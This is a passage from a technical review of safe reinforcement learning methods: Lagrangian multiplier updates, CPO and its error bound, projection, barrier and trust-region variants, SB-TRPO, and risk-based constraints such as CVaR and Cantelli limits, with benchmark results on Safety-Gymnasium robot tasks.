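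Stooke and colleagues showed that a squared penalty damps oscillations much as proportional control does, but also adds a term that can reduce the damping, depending on the cost function's curvature. Choosing κ is also difficult, because the same violation can require a large or a small change to the network.

Belouadah and colleagues address this with Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO). Let g be the violation J_c − d and ∇g its gradient with respect to the network's weights. If g changes linearly, the shortest step back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖. Suppose the violation is 10. The weights then have to move 5 units if the gradient has length 2, but only 1 unit if it has length 10. An ordinary squared penalty pushes the weights with a force of κg‖∇g‖, which is 20κ in the first case and 100κ in the second, so it pushes harder when the required step is smaller.

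CSPO corrects this by dividing by the squared length of the gradient. Its effective multiplier is

λ + α[g]₊ / (‖∇g‖² + ε)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove, and ε prevents division by zero. The algorithm calculates the gradient length once per batch and smooths it over time. With α = 0 the method is PPO-Lagrangian. The correction vanishes when the policy is feasible, so the solutions of the original constrained problem remain solutions.

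Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each and a cost limit of 25. They averaged the results over the last 100 rounds, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. The table gives the return on five of the tasks, with the cost in brackets. APPO is an augmented Lagrangian version of PPO that Dai and colleagues published in 2023.

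| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 23.12 (24.3) | 23.79 (23.7) |
| CarGoal | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) | 26.00 (25.0) | 27.11 (24.0) |
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 2,961 (24.5) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,230 (23.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 1,771 (23.1) | 2,008 (15.5) |

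CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks. It had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on eight, and on the ninth, CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit. APPO, which uses the squared penalty alone, had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal and Hopper but a lower one on the other three tasks in the table. Some of CSPO's gains are small relative to the variation between runs, and on HalfCheetah the PID version had a much higher return while staying within the limit. CSPO used different values of α for navigation (0.3) and locomotion (0.85). Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that noisy cost gradients weaken the correction. They also propose measures of how quickly a policy recovers from a violation.

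### Calculating the multiplier afresh for each batch

Gradient updates change λ a little at a time. One could instead solve for the best λ after every batch, but for a fixed policy the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ. Its minimum is at λ = 0 if the cost is below the limit and at the largest allowed λ if the cost is above it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a bang-bang response and replace the straight line with a curve that has a single minimum:

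τ log E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

R and C are the reward and cost returns of each episode in the batch, c is the average of C, and τ and β are positive constants. A simple search finds the minimum in 15 steps. Unless λ reaches zero or its upper bound, the result satisfies

λ = β(c + m − d)

where m is another average of the episode costs, in which episodes with a high penalised return R − λC count more.

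The penalty can therefore start before the average cost reaches the limit. If every episode has the same cost, m equals c and the formula becomes λ = β(2c − d). With β = 0.1 and d = 25, λ is zero up to a cost of 12.5, then rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at a cost of 25.

This rule does not use earlier violations, so the multiplier is not guaranteed to settle at its optimal value. For problems with finitely many states, Yu and colleagues proved a bound on the final violation that shrinks as β grows, but their bound on the lost reward grows with β. The method reaches the exact optimum only if β has a value that depends on the optimal multiplier, which is unknown before training.

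The tests used five runs per task. On the Ant speed-limit task, with a limit of 25, the new method ended with a return of 3,200 and a cost of 19.7, compared with 3,206 and 22.5 for PPO-Lagrangian. The methods differed more during training, when PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in 38.7% of updates on Ant and the new method in 6.7%. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the shares were 41.7% and 13.0%. The new method's multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so a policy can comply steadily without a steady multiplier.

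Part of this reduction probably comes from the safety margin. A method that settles at a cost of 20 exceeds 25 less often than one that settles near 25, and Yu and colleagues did not report PPO-Lagrangian with a stricter limit. They did test a variant of their formula that used a fixed early threshold instead of the current cost. Its violation rate on Ant was 24.8%, which suggests that starting the penalty early is not enough by itself, although this variant also settled at a higher cost of 25.5.

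On HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees only first-person images, the method stayed within the cost limit in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty, which none of the six other methods did. In the easiest version of the task Armament Burden, it earned a reward of 19.46 at a cost of 12.80, while PPO with PID control earned 8.99 at a cost of 49.79. The results for the other methods come from archived runs, so this comparison is less controlled than the one on Ant.

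### How much does the update rule matter?

Most of these tests come from the inventors of a method and use one cost limit per task. Spoor and colleagues compare automatic updates with the best fixed multiplier, without proposing a new method of their own. Their study was revised in March 2026 as *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

The study used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the Point robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box, and in the other four, walking robots must obey a speed limit. For each task, the study trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, and averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. It also rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 gives both equal weight in every task. Each setting had ten runs of 35 million steps, and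 the whole study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time.

The results for fixed values of λ show how much return is lost under a stricter limit. In the circle task, the return falls little as the cost is lowered to about 20, then steeply below that. In the button task, it falls at a roughly constant rate as the cost is lowered. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the return rises steeply with the permitted cost up to about 25, more slowly between 25 and 300, and steeply again after that. A limit of 25 can therefore be demanding in one task and lenient in another. The value of λ that produces a given cost also differs between tasks, and results varied widely between runs with the same λ.

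Spoor and colleagues then chose two cost limits per task, 10 and 25 for the Point tasks and 25 and 400 for the walking robots. For each limit, they used the curve of cost against λ to find the best fixed multiplier, λ*, and compared it with the gradient update and PID control. Among methods that met the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in seven of the 16 settings, PID control in six and the fixed λ* in two. No method met the limit in the remaining setting, PointGoal with a limit of 25.

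The Hopper results at a cost limit of 25 show a typical difficulty with a fixed value. The fixed λ* gave an average return of 1,292 at a cost of 6.3, with a standard deviation in return of 604 between runs. The gradient update gave a return of 1,683 at a cost of 24.5, with a standard deviation of 38. In the circle task, the fixed value was chosen to give a cost of 25 but gave 4.75. In theory, a fixed λ* should do as well as an adjustable one, but a value read off an averaged curve may not suit any particular run. An automatic update can correct for each run's measured cost.

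The study gives no general reason to prefer PID control to the gradient update, since the better rule depended on the task and even on the limit. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of PID gains, with no derivative term and an integral gain of 0.0001, which is 350 times smaller than the step size of the gradient update. Different gains could change the ranking. They also ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than they need, because individual runs often exceed the limit even when the average does not.

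### Learning from stored data

Off-policy algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 usually need far less new experience than PPO because they keep past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) trained SAC and TD3 for 1 to 3 million steps per task, while Spoor and colleagues used 35 million for PPO.

In the Lagrangian versions, the critics Q_r and Q_c predict the future reward and cost of an action, and the policy learns to maximise Q_r − λQ_c. Many versions also update λ from the predicted cost:

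λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[Q_c] − d))

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty using the cost measured in recent episodes. If an off-policy algorithm instead uses a cost critic whose predictions are too low, it chooses actions that are too dangerous and also lowers the penalty on them.

Cost critics tend to underestimate costs. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is 8 or 12 with equal probability. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate will pick one estimated at 8 three times out of four, so the average estimate for its chosen action is 9. The critic then uses such estimates as training targets for earlier states, which spreads the error. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' predictions with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes.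 It found consistent underestimates in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, which are both on-policy, so the bias is not limited to off-policy learning. The paper's remedy adds an artificial cost near states that the agent has recorded as unsafe.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) corrects the bias inside the critics. Several critics each predict a range of possible costs, and the algorithm pools these predictions and discards the lowest. The paper also notes that off-policy algorithms often explore with a different policy from the one they are training, so data collection can exceed the cost limit even when the trained policy stays within it.

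Liu and colleagues use measured costs to correct the critic. They estimate the critic's error as its average prediction minus the average measured cost of recent episodes. They acknowledge that the correction is rough, because the two averages cover different states and different lengths of remaining time.

Their method, SGPC, also guides the policy directly. For each stored state where the critic predicts a cost above the limit, it tries small random changes to the policy's action, looking for one with a lower predicted cost. The policy then learns to move towards that action. A second multiplier controls the strength of this guidance. Unlike λ, it doesn't fall when the policy becomes safe, so the guidance returns at full strength if the policy crosses the limit again.

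Liu and colleagues trained five policies per method on eight tasks and evaluated each for 100 episodes. With a cost limit of 25, the ordinary Lagrangian version of SAC had an average cost of 195.3 (standard deviation 389.3) on HalfCheetah. SGPC reduced the cost to 0.0 but also reduced the return from 3,322 to 2,658. On PointGoal, SGPC raised SAC's return from 20.6 to 25.6 and lowered its cost from 21.3 to 12.6. Both the SAC and TD3 versions of SGPC met the limit on all eight tasks.

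These costs are often far below the limit, so SGPC may leave some of the permitted cost unused. SGPC is also not always the best choice under a strict limit. On PointGoal with a limit of 5, the SAC and TD3 versions of SGPC earned 18.7 and 22.1, while TD3 with ordinary PID control earned 22.8 at a cost of 3.4.

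## Can every policy update be kept within the cost limit?

A Lagrangian method raises the penalty only after a policy has exceeded the cost limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is designed to prevent violations. Before each update, it estimates the new policy's cost and looks for the best update that keeps this estimate within the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far the true cost can exceed the limit after such an update. At common settings, the bound is too loose to rule out serious violations, and trained CPO policies often exceed their limits.

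### Estimating the cost of a policy that has not acted yet

CPO has data only from the current policy π, but it needs the cost of a new policy π′. An exact formula connects the two:

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[A_c(s,a)] / (1 − γ)

A cost critic can estimate the advantages A_c because they are those of the old policy. But the average runs over the states that the new policy will visit, which are unknown until it runs. CPO therefore uses the states in the old policy's data and changes only the action probabilities. This gives a surrogate, an approximation that can be calculated without running the new policy.

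Suppose an update makes a robot more likely to turn left at a junction and makes it drive faster on the left-hand path. The surrogate includes the cost of turning left more often at the old speed, and the cost of driving faster on the path at the old rate of visits. It leaves out the added cost of driving faster on the extra visits.

Achiam and colleagues bounded this error. Let D be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the old policy's states. The discounted state distributions of the two policies then differ by at most 2γD/(1 − γ) in total. Each unit of difference can matter by at most

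ε = max over s of | E[A_c(s,a)] |, with actions from π′

which is the largest change in expected cost that the new action probabilities cause in any single state. Multiplying the two and dividing by 1 − γ bounds the surrogate's error at 2γεD/(1 − γ)².

Trust-region methods measure how much a policy changes using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. D is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. If that divergence is at most δ, the error is therefore at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

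### The CPO update

At each update, CPO tries to solve this problem:

maximise E[A_r(s,a)]

subject to J_c(π) + E[A_c(s,a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ

The averages use the old policy's states and the new policy's actions. The second constraint defines the trust region. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that adds the worst-case error to the estimated cost. In theory, this stricter update never breaks the limit if the first policy is feasible. But its steps may be very small when γ is close to 1, so CPO uses the trust region instead.

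In the one-state example, where the cost limit is 0.25 per step, suppose the agent starts by taking the risky action with probability p = 0.15, and δ = 0.01. The first update can raise p to about 0.20. The trust region would let the second raise it to 0.26, but the cost limit stops p at 0.25, where it stays. The constraint on the update singles out this value, which no fixed penalty does.

For a neural network, CPO has to approximate the problem. It treats the reward and the cost as linear in the change of weights x, and the KL divergence as quadratic:

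maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c is the current violation J_c(π) − d, and the matrix H describes how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the weights. The solution has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / ν

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier for the cost and ν scales the step to fit the trust region. CPO calculates both afresh for every batch. H has a row and a column for each weight, so inverting it would be too expensive. The conjugate gradient method estimates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b without computing the inverse.

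Suppose a policy has two weights, H is the identity matrix, and the trust region is a circle of radius 1. Let g = (4, 3) and b = (10, 0), so only the first weight affects the cost. The current cost is 19 and the limit is 25. An update that ignores cost would move the weights by (0.8, 0.6), which adds 5 to the reward but raises the cost to 27. CPO instead moves them by (0.6, 0.8), which adds 4.8 to the reward and raises the cost to exactly 25.

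If the current cost is 40, no step of length 1 can reach the limit, because such a step can reduce the cost by at most 10. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows. The weights move by (−1, 0), the cost falls to 30 and the reward falls by 4. A single step can now reach the limit, and the next update of (−0.5, 0.87) lowers the cost to 25 and raises the reward by 0.6.

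The linear and quadratic approximations are accurate only for small steps, so CPO finishes with a line search. The search recalculates the surrogate cost and the KL divergence for the proposed weights and shortens the step until both are acceptable. This check reuses the old batch of data, so it cannot detect an error in the surrogate itself.

### What the guarantee is worth

When the surrogate problem has a solution, the new policy's cost satisfies

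J_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400ε. If the new action probabilities add a tenth of an unsafe step to the expected cost in the worst state, ε is 0.1 and the policy can exceed its cost limit by 140 under the bound. A cost of 0 or 1 per step has a discounted total of at most 100, so every policy already satisfies this bound. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor to about 5,600.

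The true error can be much smaller than the bound. In the one-state example, the surrogate is exact because a new policy cannot change which states the agent visits. Moving p from 0.20 to 0.25 brings the discounted cost to exactly 25, the limit. With ε = 0.05, the bound would allow a discounted cost of up to 95.

A user could make the bound meaningful by shrinking the trust region. With ε at 0.1, reducing the permitted excess from 140 to 1 would require δ to be about 20,000 times smaller and each change to the weights to be about 140 times shorter. In practice ε also shrinks as the two policies become more alike, so δ would not need to shrink this much, but learning would still be much slower.

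The theorem therefore supports CPO's design by showing that the surrogate becomes accurate as updates get smaller. However, a user cannot calculate from it how many violations to expect from a particular policy.

Even this loose bound assumes that CPO knows the current cost and the advantages exactly. In practice it estimates the cost from a batch of episodes, about 30 for the simpler robots in the tests by Ray and colleagues. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 7, so a policy with a true cost of 32 can easily appear to meet a limit of 25. The advantages come from a critic, which also makes errors. Achiam and colleagues found that one way of estimating cost advantages greatly exaggerated the cost gradient for the more complex robots, which led to unsafe steps.

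The bound also does not apply to recovery steps, and a randomly initialised policy may need many of them before it meets the cost limit. In addition, the bound covers the discounted cost rather than the undiscounted sum that Safety Gym limits.

### Does CPO keep to the limit better than a Lagrangian method?

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method on five combinations of robot and task. The robots either ran in a circle, as in Ant-Circle, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. Both methods used the same kind of trust-region update and differed only in how they set the multiplier. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. The primal-dual method usually ended with a policy within the limit, but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. Starting it with a very large multiplier prevented violations in the Point robot's tasks but could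 greatly reduce the return.

Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the reverse on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym, with a limit of 25 and three runs per task. Joshua Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, co-wrote this study. The table gives scores relative to ordinary PPO, so a violation of 1 means that a method exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
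|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned much more reward but broke the limit on almost every task. TRPO-Lagrangian uses a trust region, as CPO does, so PPO's simpler update does not explain the difference. On the tasks with Doggo, the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054. The Lagrangian methods' compliance is less impressive there, because an agent that barely moves easily avoids hazards. On the six tasks with the Point robot, however, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 with a violation of only 0.014, while CPO earned 1.005 with a violation of 0.353.

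Ray and colleagues suspected that approximation errors in CPO mattered more because their tasks were harder. Safety Gym draws a new layout for every episode, and its costs don't rise until the robot touches a hazard. The 2017 experiments reduced this second problem in all tasks but one by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. The estimate also created a safety margin, because the adjusted cost is never lower than the true one. The 2017 learning curves mostly show this adjusted cost, so they demonstrate control over a smoother quantity than the true cost.

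Ray and colleagues left this predictor out. Its absence probably explains part of the reversal, but perhaps not most of it, since CPO nearly met the true limit without the predictor in the 2017 study. Tuning may also matter. The 2017 study tried only two step sizes for the primal-dual multiplier, and Ray and colleagues tuned every method by hand and warned that their settings might not be the best.

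Another possible explanation is that CPO keeps no record of past violations. Suppose every update adds two more unsafe steps than the surrogate estimates. Each CPO update would then target a cost of 25 and produce 27. PPO-Lagrangian would keep raising its multiplier as long as the measured cost stayed above 25, so it would eventually correct the error. None of these studies isolates this effect.

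More recent results look like a small, steady error of this sort. In the 2026 comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO ended PointGoal at a cost of 26.9 (95% confidence interval about ±0.6), against a limit of 25. It also exceeded the limit on CarGoal (27.4), Hopper (28.1) and CarButton (33.3). It met the limit on PointButton and stayed well below it on Ant and Humanoid. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit on four of the nine tasks, by up to 5.5. The large gap of 2019 does not reappear on these tasks, although the two studies used different codebases and simulators.

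### Other ways to treat the boundary

**Projection.** Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), which Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues published in 2020, first takes the best step for reward and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the estimated limit. In the two-weight example, starting from a cost of 19, the first step is (0.8, 0.6) and the projection changes it to (0.6, 0.6). The cost rises to 25, as with CPO, but the reward rises by 4.2 instead of 4.8 because PCPO does not readjust the second weight after correcting the first. From a cost of 40, the same formula gives a step of (−1.5, 0.6). This step reaches the limit without a separate recovery step, but it leaves the trust region, and the estimates are less reliable outside it. On PointGoal, Belouadah and colleagues measured a return of 19.82 at a cost of 27.1 for PCPO, a lower return and a higher cost than CPO's.

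Constrained Update Projection (CUP), by Long Yang and colleagues (2022), also improves the reward first and then projects, but it uses ordinary gradient steps and a different surrogate for the costs.

**First-order solutions.** First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), by Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2020), avoids the matrix H. It first ignores the network and solves nearly the same problem as CPO over all possible policies. The solution multiplies the old probability of each action by a factor proportional to

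exp((A_r − λA_c)/τ)

where τ controls the size of the change. Gradient steps then train the network to imitate this ideal policy. If an action has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.4, then at λ = 1 and τ = 1.5 the factor is about 1.07 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Avoiding H does not always save time. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) measured 6.6 seconds per round for CPO's updates and 53.5 seconds for FOCOPS's, which could go through each batch up to 40 times. FOCOPS's results also vary by task. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, its return on HalfCheetah was 2,871, well above CSPO's 2,008, at a cost of 20.3, but its costs on PointGoal and CarGoal were about 31.

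Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), by Tengyu Xu and colleagues (2021), needs no multiplier. It takes a step to increase reward if the estimated cost is acceptable, and a step to reduce cost otherwise. In the two-weight example, the first step would raise the cost from 19 to 27 and the reward by 5, and the second would lower the cost to 17 and the reward by 4. A later variant, PCRPO, averages the two gradients when both matter and removes the parts that directly oppose each other. Wagner and colleagues argue that such methods use nearly all their updates to reduce cost when violations are frequent. They could not test this on CRPO because its code was not public.

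**Barriers and exact penalties.** Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), by Yongshuai Liu and colleagues (2020), adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective:

J_r + log(d − J_c)/t

The barrier falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, and t sets how close the policy can get. In the one-state example with t = 10, the best choice is p = 0.20, which earns 1.4 instead of the optimal 1.5. The logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, so the method must start from a feasible policy.

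Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), by Linrui Zhang and colleagues (2022), subtracts a penalty of κ·max(0, J_c − d) from the reward objective, which is zero when the policy is within the cost limit. In the one-state example, the agent always chooses the risky action if κ is below 2, the optimal Lagrange multiplier, while p = 0.25 is the best choice if κ is above 2. A user who doesn't know the optimal multiplier has to choose a large κ to be sure of exceeding it, which also magnifies errors in the estimated cost gradient.

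**A reshaped trust region.** Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), by Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), builds the limit into the measure of distance between policies. It replaces the KL divergence by

KL divergence + β × barrier divergence

and keeps this sum below δ. The barrier divergence counts a step towards the limit as longer the closer the policy already is to it. In the ideal version, the trust region around a safe policy therefore contains only safe policies, and the algorithm can maximise reward inside it without a separate cost constraint. The practical version still relies on estimated costs. If a policy turns out to be unsafe, C-TRPO switches to a recovery step like CPO's.

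The table gives returns from Belouadah and colleagues, with costs in brackets and a limit of 25.

| Task | CPO | IPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 22.58 (26.9) | 23.35 (27.5) | 19.34 (24.8) |
| PointButton | 7.02 (25.0) | 7.92 (28.6) | 6.50 (28.9) |
| CarGoal | 26.67 (27.4) | 27.41 (27.1) | 23.07 (28.3) |
| CarButton | 0.85 (33.3) | 1.13 (34.7) | 0.65 (34.8) |
| Ant | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,124 (26.6) | 3,043 (18.0) |
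| Humanoid | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,270 (30.4) | 5,451 (15.9) |
| Hopper | 1,639 (28.1) | 186 (27.1) | 1,597 (23.2) |

IPO exceeded the limit on all seven of these tasks, although its barrier is meant to keep policies strictly inside it. C-TRPO corrected CPO's overshoot on PointGoal and Hopper, with lower returns, but did worse than CPO on the other three navigation tasks. A barrier that policies can't cross in theory offers little protection if the algorithm's estimate of where it lies is wrong.

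### Limits of zero

If the limit is zero, a policy with any chance of an unsafe event is infeasible, and CPO may spend most of its training in recovery. Wagner and colleagues give a small example of how this can keep CPO from reaching the best policy. An agent can enter a room where one action safely earns a reward and another incurs a cost. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action. But at first the agent sometimes takes the unsafe action, so entering more often raises the expected cost, and CPO never increases the probability of entering. If this probability starts at 10%, the agent can never earn more than a tenth of the best return, even after it has nearly stopped taking the unsafe action.

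Wagner and colleagues' method, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), calculates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of it, usually 0.75. The rest of the update can be used to increase reward. At β = 1, the ideal version is equivalent to CPO with a limit of zero. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they proved that policies produced by the ideal update approach the lowest achievable cost and, if β is below 1, also the best return among policies with that cost.

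The practical version of SB-TRPO calculates one step to increase reward and another to reduce cost, each ignoring the other goal, and takes a weighted average of the two. In the two-weight example, the largest possible cost reduction is 10, and SB-TRPO requires 75% of that, or 7.5. It gives the cost step a weight of 0.86, and the reward falls by 2.75, compared with 4 for CPO's recovery step. If the cost step doesn't conflict with the reward, a small enough update reduces the cost without lowering the reward.

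Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. All the other methods had a cost limit of zero. The table shows the average return, counting every episode with a violation as zero, and then the share of episodes without a violation. PointGoal2 is a harder version of PointGoal with more hazards and with vases that the robot must not hit.

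| Method | CarCircle | PointGoal2 | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (99%) | 1.6 (68%) | 48 (98%) |
| CPO | 0.96 (99%) | −1.3 (86%) | −3.8 (99%) |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 (97%) | −2.2 (88%) | −18 (97%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 (81%) | 0.09 (79%) | 1.3 (33%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5 (86%) | 1.3 (47%) | 18 (57%) |

CPO and C-TRPO were often safe because they did little of the task. On CarCircle, their updates were mostly perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, which is consistent with long periods of recovery. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from the reward gradient, so they still increased reward. On Hopper, however, CPO performed about as well as SB-TRPO, with a return of 880 against 860 and negligible violations for both.

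Part of SB-TRPO's advantage arises because the other methods were trained with a cost limit of zero. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15, C-TRPO's score on PointGoal2 rose from −2.2 to 1.2, with 66% of episodes free of violations, close to SB-TRPO's result. The same change hurt C-TRPO on Swimmer, leaving fewer than 1% of its episodes free of violations. A positive limit in training can therefore work well on one task and fail on another, whereas SB-TRPO used β = 0.75 throughout.

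SB-TRPO still did not achieve zero cost on the harder tasks. On PointGoal2, about a third of its episodes contained a violation, and the average cost was 18 unsafe steps per episode. The method also can't be set to a chosen cost limit above zero, and it assumes that violations during training do no harm. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods they tested, and recommend adding safeguards that act while the trained policy is in use.

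## What if a limit on the average cost is too weak?

Suppose two policies both average 25 unsafe steps per episode, and the cost limit is 25. The steady policy takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode. The erratic policy takes none in 90% of its episodes and 250 in the other 10%. Both meet the limit, so a CMDP ranks them by reward alone.

The two policies differ on other measures. The steady policy's cost never exceeds 25, while the erratic policy's cost does in 10% of episodes. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10% level, the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes, is 25 for the steady policy and 250 for the erratic one.

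A third measure needs only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the cost per episode. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees that the cost exceeds

μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε)

with a probability of at most ε. At ε = 10% the square root equals 3. The steady policy has a standard deviation of 0, so its bound is 25. The erratic policy has a standard deviation of 75, so its bound is 25 + 3·75 = 250.

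### Kinds of limit and how they relate

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint. The table lists the main ones, plus limits on CVaR and on Cantelli's bound. C is the total cost of an episode and cₜ is the cost of step t.

| Limit | Formula | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[C] ≤ 25 | meets it | meets it |
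| Chance | P(C > 25) ≤ 10% | meets it | just meets it |
| CVaR | mean of the worst 10% ≤ 25 | meets it | breaks it |
| Cantelli | μ + 3σ ≤ 25 | meets it | breaks it |
| Almost-sure budget | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | meets it | breaks it |
| State-wise, w = 0 | P(cₜ ≤ w) = 1 for every t | breaks it | breaks it |

If no episode costs more than 25, the worst 10% cannot average more than 25, so an almost-sure budget implies the CVaR limit. The CVaR limit implies the expected limit, because the worst 10% of episodes average at least as much as all episodes do. It also implies the chance limit, because if more than 10% of episodes exceeded 25, the worst 10% would average more than 25.

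Tangri and Calliess (2026) explain in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that a policy that meets the Cantelli limit also meets the CVaR limit. The Cantelli limit is based on the worst distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, so it also rejects some safe policies. For example, a policy that costs 0 in half its episodes and 25 in the other half never exceeds 25, but its Cantelli bound is 12.5 + 3·12.5 = 50.

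A policy can meet the expected limit and violate the chance limit, or the reverse. A policy with a cost of 30 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest averages only 15, but it exceeds 25 half the time. The chance limit ignores how far an episode goes over 25. If the erratic policy's bad episodes had 1,000 unsafe steps instead of 250, it would average 100 and still meet the 10% chance limit.

A strict enough limit on the average also limits the chance of a violation. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step is no larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. An average of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode therefore leaves at least 90% of episodes free of violations. But a limit set this way can be far stricter than necessary. If a bad episode typically contains 20 unsafe steps, an average of 0.1 allows only one bad episode in 200.

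Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, argue that a self-driving car needs a state-wise limit, because it must keep its distance at all times and a collision can happen in a single step. A state-wise limit does not cap the total cost. For example, 1,000 steps that each cost 0.5 satisfy a limit of 0.6 per step but add up to 500. A state-wise limit and a limit on the total are equivalent when both are zero, or when the limit on each step is whatever remains of the episode's budget.

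### Limiting CVaR inside a trust region

CPO can estimate a new policy's average cost from old data because the average is a sum of contributions from single steps. CVaR has no such form. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, avoid the problem by assuming that the discounted cost of an episode follows a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. CVaR then depends only on the mean and standard deviation:

CVaR = μ + kσ

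where k is about 1.76 at the 10% level.

TRC trains an additional critic to predict the square of the future cost and uses this prediction to calculate the standard deviation. It then estimates how an update would change both quantities and bounds the resulting CVaR. Like CPO, TRC drops the error term from the exact bound and relies on the trust region to keep it small. Its recovery step lowers CVaR instead of the average cost.

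Kim and Oh tested TRC on several simulated robots and on a real wheeled robot, Jackal. They reported a 1.93-fold improvement in performance over earlier methods, and TRC met its constraints in every task.

Assuming that costs are Gaussian can badly underestimate the danger. For the erratic policy, the formula gives a CVaR of about 157 instead of 250. Tangri and Calliess later measured the error of this assumption for trained policies. In EcoAnt, where a simulated four-legged robot has a limited energy budget, the budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. If costs were Gaussian, about one episode in a billion would exceed it. The trained policies exceeded it in about 0.2% of episodes, roughly two million times as often. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.6% at this distance, which overestimates the risk rather than underestimating it.

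### Why rare violations are hard to learn from

An algorithm can also estimate the tail directly from episodes, without assuming its shape, but a strict limit concerns events that seldom appear in the data. If 2% of episodes exceed the budget, a batch of 30 episodes contains no violation 55% of the time, and so gives the algorithm no information about which actions lead to one. CVaR at the 2% level has a similar problem, because the worst 2% of 1,000 episodes is only 20 episodes.

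Tangri and Calliess analysed how the noise in each estimate compares with the quantity that the algorithm is estimating. For N episodes, the relative variance grows in proportion to

- 1/(pN) for a chance limit, where p is the probability of exceeding the budget
- 1/(εN) for CVaR at level ε
- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli limit, where f is the share of episodes with any cost at all

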